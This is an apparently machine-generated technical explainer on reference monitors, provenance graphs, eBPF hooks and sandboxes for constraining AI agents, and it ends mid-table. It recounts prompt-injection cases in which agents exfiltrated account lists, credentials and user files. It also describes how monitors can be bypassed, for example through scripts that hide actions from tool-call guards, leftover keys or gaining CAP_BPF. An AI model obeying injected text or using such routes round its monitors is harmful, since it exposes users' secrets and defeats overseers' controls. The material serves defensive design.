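# Whole-system provenance tracking and reference monitors for auditing and constraining AI agents

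## What reference monitors and provenance graphs are

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program, and allows or refuses it according to a policy. A provenance graph records influence by tracking which process read which file, what that process wrote afterwards, and which process read the result. The reference monitor comes from a 1972 study for the United States Air Force. Provenance graphs come from work on where data originates, and have had a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) since 2013. Both are relevant to AI agents because an agent that can run commands acts on a computer through the operating system, as any other program does, and the operating system can record and block those actions.

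An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, planning steps and carrying them out through tools, including shell commands.

### How one tool call becomes a tree of processes

A language model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, maintains the session, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Each request is a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as "run this command". *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of how agents use operating-system resources, describes how the harness parses the request, starts a new process inside a sandboxed container, collects the output and returns it to the model for the next round.

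The harness has no direct view of what that new process does. A process is a running program. To open a file, start another program or reach the network, it has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Suppose the command is "run the tests". The shell makes a copy of itself (`fork`) and loads the test runner into the copy (`execve`). The test runner opens source files (`openat2`) and starts a compiler, the compiler starts helper programs, and one of the tests opens a network connection (`connect`). The result is a tree of processes with the harness at its root, and each process makes its own system calls.

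The trees vary a great deal in size. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and counted `execve` events, or program starts. MetaGPT averaged 117.2 per tool call and CAMEL 3.0. Part of that gap arises because Hong used each framework's own definition of a tool call. Even so, a single CAMEL tool call started three programs on average. The calls themselves are often compound. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison of tool interfaces for office-work agents, between 88% and 97% of shell calls contained pipes, loops, redirections or similar constructs, though the median call held only 1.5 to 4 commands.

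The agent's log usually contains the tool call and the text it returned. It doesn't show what programs further down the process tree did unless somebody has modified them to report it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. When the agent runs the script, the log records that a script ran, and a guard that looks for commits in tool calls finds none.

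Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, compared recording from inside the application with recording from the kernel. Their agent started a script, the script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read the renamed file. Langfuse, which records traces from inside agent applications, captured nothing after the application's own events. Agent-Warden, which records from the kernel, captured the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. Cui and colleagues designed the workload to produce exactly that chain, so the test shows that the gap exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Langfuse can also follow a chain if every program in it passes along a shared trace identifier, but an unrelated script wouldn't normally do that.

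The gap matters for security as well as debugging because agents don't always do what their users ask. The standard example is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in some outside material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this works because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to separate them. In *AgentSight* (2025), Zheng, Yu and colleagues staged such an attack by telling an agent to download and build a C project whose README file sent it to a web page with hidden text. The agent ended up sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. An agent can also do harm by mistake, without an attacker. In both cases the tool call may look harmless while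 the system calls do the damage.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and background checks don't protect against someone who is allowed to use the machine and can write programs for it. Anderson (1972) argued in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position as Anderson's "malicious user". It has legitimate access, it can write and run arbitrary programs, and nobody can guarantee in advance what it will try.

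Anderson divided the system into *subjects*, which act (users and programs), and *objects*, which subjects act upon (data, programs, devices, and also other subjects). The reference monitor stands between them and checks each reference against a list of what that subject may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a subject can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
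- The system must always invoke it, a property that later writers call *complete mediation*. If some programs may skip the check, those programs have become part of the security mechanism, and they have to meet the requirements too.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, or *verifiable*. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case, or that it always runs.

He applied these to the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always apply. The supervisor itself could be considered the reference monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to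 analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security guarantee. It includes the reference monitor and everything the monitor depends on. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor inside the base, and the model outside. The model is then a possible attacker, and the base has to withstand whatever it does, much as a kernel has to withstand any system calls a hostile process makes.

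A second language model used as the monitor can help to spot trouble, but it fails Anderson's third requirement because nobody can prove that it will apply a policy correctly every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time and observes that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A rule in the agent's own prompt is even weaker because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that this text can override any such rule, however carefully worded.

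Anderson also stated explicitly that the concept assumes the system knows who each user is, the hardware works, and the building and communication lines are secure. The assumption about identity causes some trouble with agents because an agent often runs under its user's account, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two by account name.

### One request to open a file

Take a process that belongs to an agent and asks to read `.env`, a file in which developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. The process is the subject, the file is the object, and reading is the kind of access. The policy can take the form of a matrix, which Anderson borrowed from a paper by Graham and Denning of the same year, with a row for each subject and a column for each object:

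| Subject | `README.md` | `.env` | `report.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's shell | read | no access | read, write |
| The deployment script | read | read | no access |

The process makes the `openat2` system call with the file's path and the mode "read". The kernel finds the file and, before opening it, runs the monitor's check. The monitor looks up the row for the agent's shell and the column for `.env`, finds no access, and denies the request. The kernel then returns an error code to the process. If the process had requested `README.md`, the kernel would have returned a file descriptor, a number that the process uses for its later reads.

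### How Linux supplies the mechanism

The kernel directly controls the disk, network card and memory, and the processor prevents ordinary programs from bypassing it. This makes the kernel a good place for a monitor. An agent can write its program in any language, hide it in a script or start it from a detached process, but the program still needs the kernel to open a file.

A *hook* is a fixed point in the kernel where a monitor's code runs when an operation is attempted or completed. Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework of hooks that the kernel reaches just before it acts on a file, a process or a network socket. Code at an LSM hook can refuse the operation. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (Alam and Wang, 2021) reports that LPM, an earlier provenance recorder, placed 170 hooks of its own, one for each LSM authorisation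 hook.

Monitors used to need changes to the kernel itself, but eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, removes much of that work. Its name, extended Berkeley Packet Filter, comes from its first use, on network traffic. The kernel loads a program only if a verifier can establish that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. The program then attaches to a hook and runs whenever the hook's event occurs. It can keep state between events in tables called maps and send records to an ordinary program through a buffer. A program attached to a tracepoint, a hook for observation, can record the event, and *ContractWarden* (2026) notes that one attached to an LSM hook can also deny it.

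A system has to refuse an operation before it runs, but it does better to record the operation afterwards, because a failed attempt moves no data. Cui and colleagues update their record only after the kernel reports success.

Anderson required complete mediation, but a monitor covers only the operations its hooks cover. Agent-Warden's prototype, for example, misses files that a process reads by mapping them into its memory, and requests that go through `io_uring`, Linux's newer interface for input and output. Anderson's verifiability requirement is harder to meet, because the Linux kernel is many times the size of the supervisor he rejected, and all of it is in the trusted computing base. Researchers have settled for checking less. Alam and Wang count LPM as verifiable because its hooks follow the LSM hooks, whose placement other researchers have tested, but good hook placement doesn't show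 that the rest of the kernel is free of bugs. The eBPF verifier establishes only that a monitoring program is safe to run, not that its policy is right. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the verifier and the program that loads the monitor are sound, and in practice everyone who builds on Linux has to assume something similar.

### A provenance graph with four nodes

Suppose process A reads `.env`, process A then writes `report.txt`, and process B reads `report.txt`. The provenance graph has four nodes, two files and two processes, and three edges in the direction in which data could have moved:

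`.env` → process A → `report.txt` → process B

An investigator who notices process B doing something odd can follow the edges backwards to `.env`, or, after learning that `.env` has leaked, follow them forwards to everything its contents may have reached. A list of processes that opened `.env` would omit process B, because it never opened the file.

Edges need times or sequence numbers to show the order of events. If process A wrote the report before reading `.env`, for example, the secret cannot be in the report. If process B later writes to `.env`, the graph acquires a loop in which every node seems to have caused every other. Recorders avoid such loops by creating a new node for each version of an object. A recorder that takes its events from the kernel and covers all activity on the machine produces *whole-system provenance*. Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow all do this.

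W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a common vocabulary. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An *activity*, such as a running process, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity. Agents include people, organisations and running software, so both the AI agent and its user qualify, and the relation "acted on behalf of" connects them. In these terms, process A *used* `.env`, `report.txt` *was generated by* process A, and process B *was informed by* process A.

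Process A read `.env` and wrote `report.txt`, but under W3C's definition this does not establish that `report.txt` *was derived from* `.env`. Use followed by generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. For example, a painter may mix a paint that never touches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. The kernel can record that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether any of the first file's content ended up in the second. An edge in a system-level provenance graph therefore represents possible influence, and a monitor that treats it as certain will sometimes refuse harmless actions.

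### Why a monitor needs the graph

Anderson's matrix gives the same answer for a given subject and object regardless of what the subject did earlier, but many of the rules people want for agents depend on earlier events. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects to find out what ActPlane would have to enforce. About 16% of the policies depended on the order of events or on where data had been, and 81% of the projects had at least one such policy. Examples include "Run the full test suite before committing" and "Data read from .env must not reach the network."

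A matrix alone cannot handle the second case. If it lets process B open network connections, the secret can leave through B, but if it denies them to all of the agent's processes, the agent cannot download a library. The right decision depends on whether `.env` is upstream of the process making the request, which the provenance graph records. A monitor can avoid searching the graph at each request by keeping a label on each process and file that lists the sources that may have influenced it. The monitor copies the label along each new edge and checks only the label when a request arrives.

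A provenance graph alone can record an attack but not stop it. Agent-Warden, for example, records actions without blocking them, and denial is listed as future work. In the AgentSight test, the trace covered the attack from the first web page to the transfer of the account list. That trace is excellent evidence for an investigator, but it did not prevent the transfer.

A record that the agent can edit, or that misses some of its actions, is a poor basis for a decision, so Alam and Wang want provenance recorders themselves to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. *AgentKernel* (2026) similarly argues that provenance for agents should be a basic function of the operating system, because agents may not maintain annotations in the application. But basing decisions on history adds the labels and the code that spreads them to the trusted computing base, which enlarges the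 part of the system that Anderson requires to be small enough to verify.

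## Deciding what the monitor must stop and where to place it

Anderson's monitor controls a subject that nobody trusts. With an AI agent, it is less obvious who that subject is, because harm can start with the model, its user, or a stranger who wrote a web page the agent reads. The answer affects where the monitor has to be. A monitor that only has to catch careless mistakes can be part of the harness. If the agent may be following an attacker's instructions, the monitor cannot depend on anything the agent can edit or bypass.

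### Who is untrusted

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divided the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. These categories can overlap. In an internal exercise that February, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request would not have flagged them, because the user had pasted in the instructions. Blocking the agent's access to the credentials or its connection to the outside server would have prevented the leak.

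Researchers make different assumptions about whom and what to trust. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) assumes an honest user and an attacker who controls what the agent's tools return. Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane for an agent that may be entirely compromised, but they trust any policy that a privileged process loaded before the agent started, even if another language model wrote it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) also treats local administrators as untrusted, since they might misuse an emergency override.

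Each design also assumes the agent lacks certain privileges. ActPlane's guarantee fails if the agent obtains `CAP_BPF`, the Linux privilege for loading eBPF programs. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing connections until a separate verifier approves or rejects them. Its eBPF hook covers every process in the agent's control group, a set of processes the kernel manages together. On machines without eBPF, it uses a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account, which is reliable only if the agent is not root inside its container.

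A defender should be able to answer these questions before choosing a placement:

- Who may be hostile? Candidates include the model, the user, the authors of anything the agent reads, other agents and local administrators.
- What can the agent not do? It should normally be unable to become root, load eBPF programs, or edit the monitor's policy and records.
- Which credentials can the agent's processes read?
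- Which effects matter? Reading a secret, writing outside the project, contacting an unapproved server and changing a cloud resource need different checks.
- Who writes the policy, and can the agent change it after it starts?
- What happens if the monitor fails to start or loses contact with a service it needs?
- What does the guarantee leave out? Timing channels and harmful text inside a permitted message are common exclusions.

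### One script at three boundaries

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a project's documentation. The agent requests the command `python refresh_docs.py`, and the harness accepts it. The script rewrites files under `docs/`, edits a configuration file that the user never mentioned, and uploads data to an outside server.

| Placement | What the monitor can observe | What it has about the task | What complete mediation depends on |
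|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call boundary | The command, its arguments and the text it returns | The user's request and earlier tool results | Every action is a tool call, and no tool has effects beyond those its arguments reveal |
| Kernel | Each program start, file access and connection, with the process responsible | Only what somebody has put into its rules | The hooks cover every relevant operation, the kernel is sound, and the agent cannot remove the hooks |
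| Network or credential boundary | The destination or requested operation, and the content if the monitor can decrypt it | The identity or approval behind the request | There is no other way out, and no service accepts credentials from elsewhere |

A monitor at the tool-call boundary is best placed to detect that nobody asked for an upload, but the upload does not appear in the command that runs the script. The monitor could read the script first, though the script might load other code or download more of it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a small case of the same problem. Users can list commands to run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code compares the list with the text of each command. An entry for `docker` does not match a script that calls `docker` internally, or even `/usr/local/bin/docker`. This is safe because a command that doesn't match stays in the sandbox,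 but a list of forbidden commands with the same matching would let the script through.

At the kernel, the configuration edit and the upload are separate system calls, and the monitor can refuse either. But the edits to `docs/` and to the configuration file are both writes to a path, and the system call doesn't show which one the user wanted. The monitor can read the upload's network address but often not its contents, because they are usually encrypted before they reach the kernel. Some effects happen inside another service. Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane's hooks missed file uploads over WebDAV, a web protocol for shared files, and changes to databases in service containers.

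A network monitor can stop the upload but has no control over the configuration file. If the main worry is that an agent will damage the project it is working on, even a perfect network monitor won't help much.

### What projects ask of their agents

The 1,361 policies that Zheng and colleagues classified for ActPlane give some idea of how many rules each placement could handle. The policies came from 2,116 statements in 84 instruction files, named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, across 64 projects. A statement counted as a policy if it required, forbade or set conditions on an action, and the rest described the project.

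| What a check of the policy needs | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain the reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` in code |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| History across several events | 16% | Update the documentation when behaviour changes |

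Zheng and colleagues call the other 83% of policies "system-observable". That is much more than a kernel monitor can enforce, because the largest group concerns the contents of files. A hook can detect that the agent wrote a file, but checking whether the code uses `const` requires a linter, a program that inspects source code for style and errors. Zheng and colleagues consider 607 of the policies, or 45%, enforceable at system hooks.

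Most policies also leave out information that the monitor needs. Of the 1,127 system-observable policies, only 26.4% named all the commands and paths involved. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the repository, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Among the policies that depend on history, 95% required one of these two kinds of context. So the kernel has the events, but the harness has most of the information needed to interpret them. ActPlane has an agent translate the policies into a rule language that the kernel can enforce.

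The percentages are approximate because language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human annotators checked a sample of 100. The study also favours recent AI-agent projects, and many of the policies concern good working habits rather than attacks. The 45% is therefore a share of what developers write down, not the share of attacks that a kernel monitor would stop.

### Monitors in front of the tools

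Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each call passes through four layers of checks, any of which can deny it: fixed limits such as protected paths, a provenance graph, constraints derived from the tool's input format, and the operator's rules.

The nodes of the graph are tool calls and the data they return. Individual fields can have their own nodes, so a contact's name can be trusted while the email address is not. A call gets the lowest trust level of any data upstream of it. If the agent reads an untrusted email, passes the text through a formatting tool and tries to send the result, the send call still gets the email's low trust level.

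ARM also records denials. When a monitor refuses to let an agent read a protected file, the agent may learn that the file exists and can reveal this in a later message. An ordinary provenance graph would have no edge between the denied read and the message because the read returned no data. ARM adds a node for the denied call, draws an edge from it to the next call, and refuses that call too.

Chinaei acknowledges that this is a crude test of influence. It blocks harmless calls that happen to follow a denial, and it can miss a leak that takes several steps. The published algorithm may also block more than intended. Refusing the next call creates another denial node with an edge to the following call, so if the algorithm is read literally, one denial could block the rest of the session.

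Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-written attacks. ARM blocked all three, taking less than a millisecond per decision, while a simpler check of the agent's history missed them all. But catching each attack required a feature that the simpler check lacked, so the result mostly confirms that those features work as designed. Chinaei did not measure how often ARM would obstruct ordinary work.

Chinaei claims all three of Anderson's properties for ARM. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, which is small enough to read. The claim of complete mediation is weaker because it depends on whoever deploys ARM routing every call through the proxy. In the documentation example, the request to run `refresh_docs.py` goes through the proxy, but the script's own actions do not.

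Another difficulty is that one tool call can mix trusted and untrusted values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should influence the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that assigns one label to the whole call has to either block the legitimate task or let the page change the recipient.

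PACT checks each argument of a tool call separately. It gives every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) or control (a setting that changes the tool's behaviour). It also records each value's sources and trust level. When PACT combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both and the lower trust level. Before the call runs, PACT checks that each value is trusted enough for its role and doesn't come from a source the role forbids. It can therefore accept content from a web page but reject a target from the same page.

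PACT completed every legitimate task and stopped every attack in Fan and colleagues' own test suites when it was given correct provenance. They also ran it with automatic labelling on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections. It reached 100% security with the three strongest of five models, but those agents completed only 38.1–46.4% of their tasks. That is 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier design that separates planning from the processing of untrusted tool output. Labelling seems to be the main obstacle. On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic system assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4%.

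PACT treats a shell command as one argument with the role "command". It can prevent a web page from determining that argument, which would stop many prompt injections. But it can't check the files and connections that the command then uses, because they aren't separate arguments. Fan and colleagues also exclude cases where the model chooses a dangerous tool using only trusted values.

### What static sandboxes can express

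Linux can already restrict a program in several ways. *seccomp* filters the system calls it can make. *AppArmor* applies a profile of permitted files and privileges. *Landlock* lets a process give up some of its own and its children's access to files and the network. These restrictions apply however the program started, so they still bind `refresh_docs.py` even when an accepted command launched it. They suit rules such as "write only inside the project directory" or "no network access".

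Sandboxes with fixed access lists are much less suited to rules about actions. Pushing to the main branch and pushing to another branch use the same program and the same server, so a sandbox that controls access to the server has to permit both or neither. A fixed list also cannot permit a commit only after the tests have passed. A blunter rule is sometimes enough. If the agent doesn't need to read `.env`, for example, blocking the file is simpler than tracking where its contents go.

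Zheng and colleagues also object that a sandbox returns only a generic error such as `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). The agent doesn't learn which policy it broke or how to comply, and may try something else.

A monitor that uses eBPF still has these limits if its rules are fixed lists. Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes Vigil, which attaches to LSM hooks and checks file opens, connections and program starts against lists of paths, addresses and commands. Vigil follows the agent's process tree through each `fork`, so it can restrict the agent's `node` process without affecting one that belongs to a code editor. But it enforces only rules about single events, because it doesn't take into account what a process has read when it checks that process's connections.

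Rules that match a program's name have another weakness at any level of the system. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rule about `git` doesn't cover a different program that does the same job, although that program's writes and connections still reach the hooks.

### Monitors at the network and credential boundary

*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor on the path between agents. Each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects from the host. eBPF hooks redirect all of the agent's traffic to a guard in a separate virtual machine, while the agent's code calls `connect` as usual.

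When one agent contacts another, their guards first open a channel encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The responding guard then supplies evidence about the software it is running and a value derived from that channel, so that nobody can reuse the evidence on another connection. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a short-lived token listing what the first agent may ask for. The receiving guard releases the message only after checking the token.

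Wu and colleagues give no measurements. They claim, based on the design, that agents cannot bypass the guard, but they haven't tested this. The design also doesn't address edits to local files.

He and Yu control credentials instead. In their system the agent has no lasting credentials for changing production infrastructure and has to propose each change. They give the example of an agent that wants to open a port in a cloud firewall:

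1. The agent proposes the port and the range of addresses.
2. A separate approval service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for that change.
3. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate is still valid and unused.
4. It compares the current state of the system with the state at approval. If somebody has removed the subnet in the meantime, it refuses.
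5. Otherwise it creates a short-lived credential for that one operation, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

If the broker cannot reach the service that lists revoked certificates, it refuses the change. This arrangement suits agents because it works however obscure the script is. If `refresh_docs.py` calls the cloud provider directly, it has no credential to present. The guarantee depends on the provider rejecting every identity except the broker's, as He and Yu say. One old access key left on the agent's machine could let a script bypass the broker.

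A list of approved destinations can in effect allow every function available at those addresses, for every account. Anthropic found this with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply both instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at the approved address. Anthropic now has a proxy that inspects this traffic and accepts only the session's own token.

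### What Anthropic's agents ship with

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. Cowork runs code on the user's computer in a virtual machine that has its own Linux kernel, and keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. Claude Code works directly on the user's machine, and at first relied on asking permission before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. It added a sandbox, which reduced prompts by 84%.

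According to Anthropic's documentation, that sandbox is off by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, with an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets. With the default settings, `refresh_docs.py` could write to a temporary directory and anywhere inside the project except a list of protected files, so the unwanted configuration edit would probably succeed. The script could also read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Its upload would have to go through a proxy that checks the server's name, and the user would normally get a prompt the first time a command needed a new server. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it cannot distinguish between two accounts on an approved server.

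Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Built-in file tools, local MCP servers and user-configured helper scripts run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a container or a similar sandbox if users want one boundary around everything. By default, Claude may retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, with approval depending on the user's settings, and commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start. Administrators can disable both behaviours.

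Users can also hide credentials from sandboxed commands. On Linux, the command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved servers. This resembles He and Yu's broker on a small scale, but the real credential still has all its usual permissions.

Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams found that the software they use to monitor employees' computers could not observe activity inside the agent's virtual machine, which appeared to the host as a single opaque process. A provenance recorder in the host's kernel has the same problem. To observe the agent's processes individually, a recorder has to run in the virtual machine's own kernel, where an agent that became root might be able to interfere with it.

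## Recording what the agent's processes do as a provenance graph

A recorder in the right kernel receives a stream of events, such as program starts, reads and writes. For each event, it has to identify the process and file involved and store an edge between them. Researchers solved most of these problems for ordinary programs between 2006 and 2017, and the recorders for AI agents reuse many of their solutions. Another option is to build the graph afterwards from Linux's ordinary audit log, but according to *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018), this makes it harder to ensure that the graph is complete and correct.

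### From a system call to an edge

An early recorder, PASS, shows the basic procedure. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006), in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, built it into the Linux kernel and a file system, and explained it with the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file `a` and puts the result in file `b`:

1. The shell starts a new process and opens `b` as its output.
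2. The process loads the `sort` program with `execve`. PASS gives the process a record containing the program file, the command line, the environment variables, the kernel version and the loaded kernel modules.
3. `sort` reads `a`, and PASS adds a reference to `a` to the process's record.
4. `sort` writes to `b`, and PASS adds a reference to the process to the record for `b`.
5. The process closes both files, and PASS writes the history of `b` to a database inside the kernel.

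The references in steps 3 and 4 are the edges, and they point from the result back to its source, as W3C's relations do. Reading a large file takes many `read` calls, so PASS drops exact duplicates of these references. A pipe, which passes one program's output to another, needs no special treatment because the kernel keeps an *inode* for it. An inode is the kernel's internal record of a file, separate from the file's name.

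PASS keeps processes in its graph only while they are in memory. When it saves a file's history, it copies in the records of the processes that contributed to the file. A process that never contributes to a saved file therefore leaves no record in the database. This was acceptable for PASS's main purpose, helping scientists and programmers reproduce their files, but it is a serious gap when investigating an agent, whose most harmful process may only read a secret and send it over the network.

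### When a file becomes a new version

A recorder can avoid loops by creating a new node for each version of an object, but it has to decide when a new version begins. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues give the example of two processes, P and Q. P reads `a` and then writes `b`. Q reads `b` and then writes `a`. Both read before either of them writes. If each file has only one node, the graph is a circle:

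`a` → P → `b` → Q → `a`

A new version at each write gives two separate chains:

`a` (version 0) → P → `b` (version 1)

`b` (version 0) → Q → `a` (version 1)

This is correct, since neither process read anything that the other wrote.

But a program may write to the same file thousands of times, so PASS starts a new version only when the last process closes the file or when a program forces the data to disk. PASS checks each new edge before adding it, and if the edge would complete a loop, it merges the processes in the loop into a single node with their combined history. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues preferred this to starting another version because data that goes round a loop once often does so again, and each round would add more versions. But merging loses information. In the example, `a` and `b` would both appear to depend on both processes.

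CamFlow, a later recorder, creates a new version of any object that receives information, including a process. Suppose a process writes a report, reads `.env` and then writes a log. The report comes from the version of the process that had not yet read `.env`, and the log from the version that had. The graph therefore shows that the secret could be in the log but not in the report. CamFlow's documentation also describes a setting that creates new versions only when needed to avoid a loop, and another that leaves out repeated edges. These settings make the graph smaller, but an auditor who needs to know when and how often a process read a file may want the full record.

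### What Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow added

PASS intercepted system calls, but the kernel doesn't use system calls for its own actions. For example, when a process runs a script, the kernel starts the script's interpreter itself. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) argued in *Hi-Fi* that a recorder at the system-call layer misses such actions, so they put theirs at the LSM hooks, which cover them too. Hi-Fi also records processes, messages and network traffic, whether or not they affect a saved file.

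Hi-Fi's kernel code writes each record to a *ring buffer*, a fixed area of memory that an ordinary program called the handler empties. The handler can save the records locally or send them to another machine. Early prototypes produced a continuous stream of records even when the computer was idle, because they also recorded the handler reading the log. Pohly and colleagues solved this by marking the handler as opaque, so that Hi-Fi records its actions only if they change the file system.

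Hi-Fi is also designed to leave no gap in the record at startup or shutdown. It starts before the kernel can create the ring buffer, so it keeps the earliest records in a one-kilobyte temporary buffer. At shutdown, the handler runs once more after all other processes have stopped. Files already on the disk have no recorded history, so a separate utility goes through the file system and creates a starting record for each one. The same problem arises with agents, which usually begin work in a project full of existing files.

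*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) introduced Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), which extends Hi-Fi's design. LPM places a hook directly after each LSM permission check, so it records only operations that the kernel has authorised. A recorder that runs during the check may record an access that the kernel then refuses. LPM's kernel module gives each file a version number that increases with every write, and records the addresses and ports of network connections. LPM supports several kinds of storage. One compresses the records into a file and handled up to 400,000 events per second on the test machine, but the file is slow to search. Another keeps the graph in memory for fast queries and handled more than 150,000 events per second.

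LPM and PASS were hard to maintain because they added hooks throughout the kernel. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which uses the hooks that Linux already had. Two of CamFlow's designers had worked on those earlier systems and had eventually declared the code unmaintainable. Linux calls CamFlow's code after all other security modules, so CamFlow doesn't record an access that one of them has blocked. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files and LPM changed 74, but CamFlow changed only nine. Moving CamFlow from Linux 4.4 to 4.9 required resolving conflicts in eight lines.

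CamFlow can produce a lot of data. Opening one file may create several edges, because CamFlow also records permission checks on the directories in the file's path. Users can therefore choose to record only part of the system's activity, such as where information from a particular file goes. Pasquier and colleagues point out that this choice limits which questions users can answer from the record. For example, finding out where a secret went requires a record of every flow out of the file that held it, and finding out what went into a report requires a record of every flow into the report.

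### Agent-Warden's four rules

Cui and colleagues use eBPF for Agent-Warden, which starts from the agent and records where its influence goes. Each process and each ordinary file has a one-bit label. A label of 1 means that the agent's activity may have influenced the object. The agent's own process starts with 1, and four rules spread the label:

- **Process to child.** A new process inherits its parent's label. If it then loads a different program, it keeps the label, and Agent-Warden adds an edge from the old program to the new one.
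- **Process to file.** When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
- **File to reader.** When a process reads a labelled file, the process gets the label, even if the agent did not start it.
- **Exiting child to parent.** When a labelled process ends, its parent gets the label.

The last rule is the most speculative. A child often returns its output to its parent through a pipe, which Agent-Warden doesn't record, so the rule preserves connections that would otherwise be lost. But the parent gets the label even if it ignores the output. Cui and colleagues accept these errors to track the short-lived helper processes that agents often use.

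They also express the rules as a formula. Put all the processes and files in a fixed order, and their labels form a row vector $\tau$ of zeros and ones. Each event has a matrix $C$ that is zero except for a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the receiver. For a read, the source is the file. For a write, a process start, a program load or an exit, it is the process that acts. The new labels are then

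$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, and $\lor$ is OR applied to each entry. In other words, if the source has the label, the receiver gets it, and nothing else changes. Agent-Warden doesn't actually multiply matrices. Its eBPF program updates one label and sends one edge through a ring buffer to an ordinary program, which builds the graph.

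The formula can change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse, so a labelled file keeps its label even if an unrelated program later replaces all its contents.

### The labels at each step of the test

The chain that Langfuse missed in Cui and colleagues' test shows the rules at work. The agent starts a script, which writes `intermediate_config.tmp` and then uses the program `mv` to rename it `target_cpuinfo`. A monitoring script that has nothing to do with the agent later starts the program `cat`, which reads the renamed file. With the vector in the order agent, script, file, `mv`, `cat`, monitoring script, the formula gives these labels:

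| Event | Rule | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
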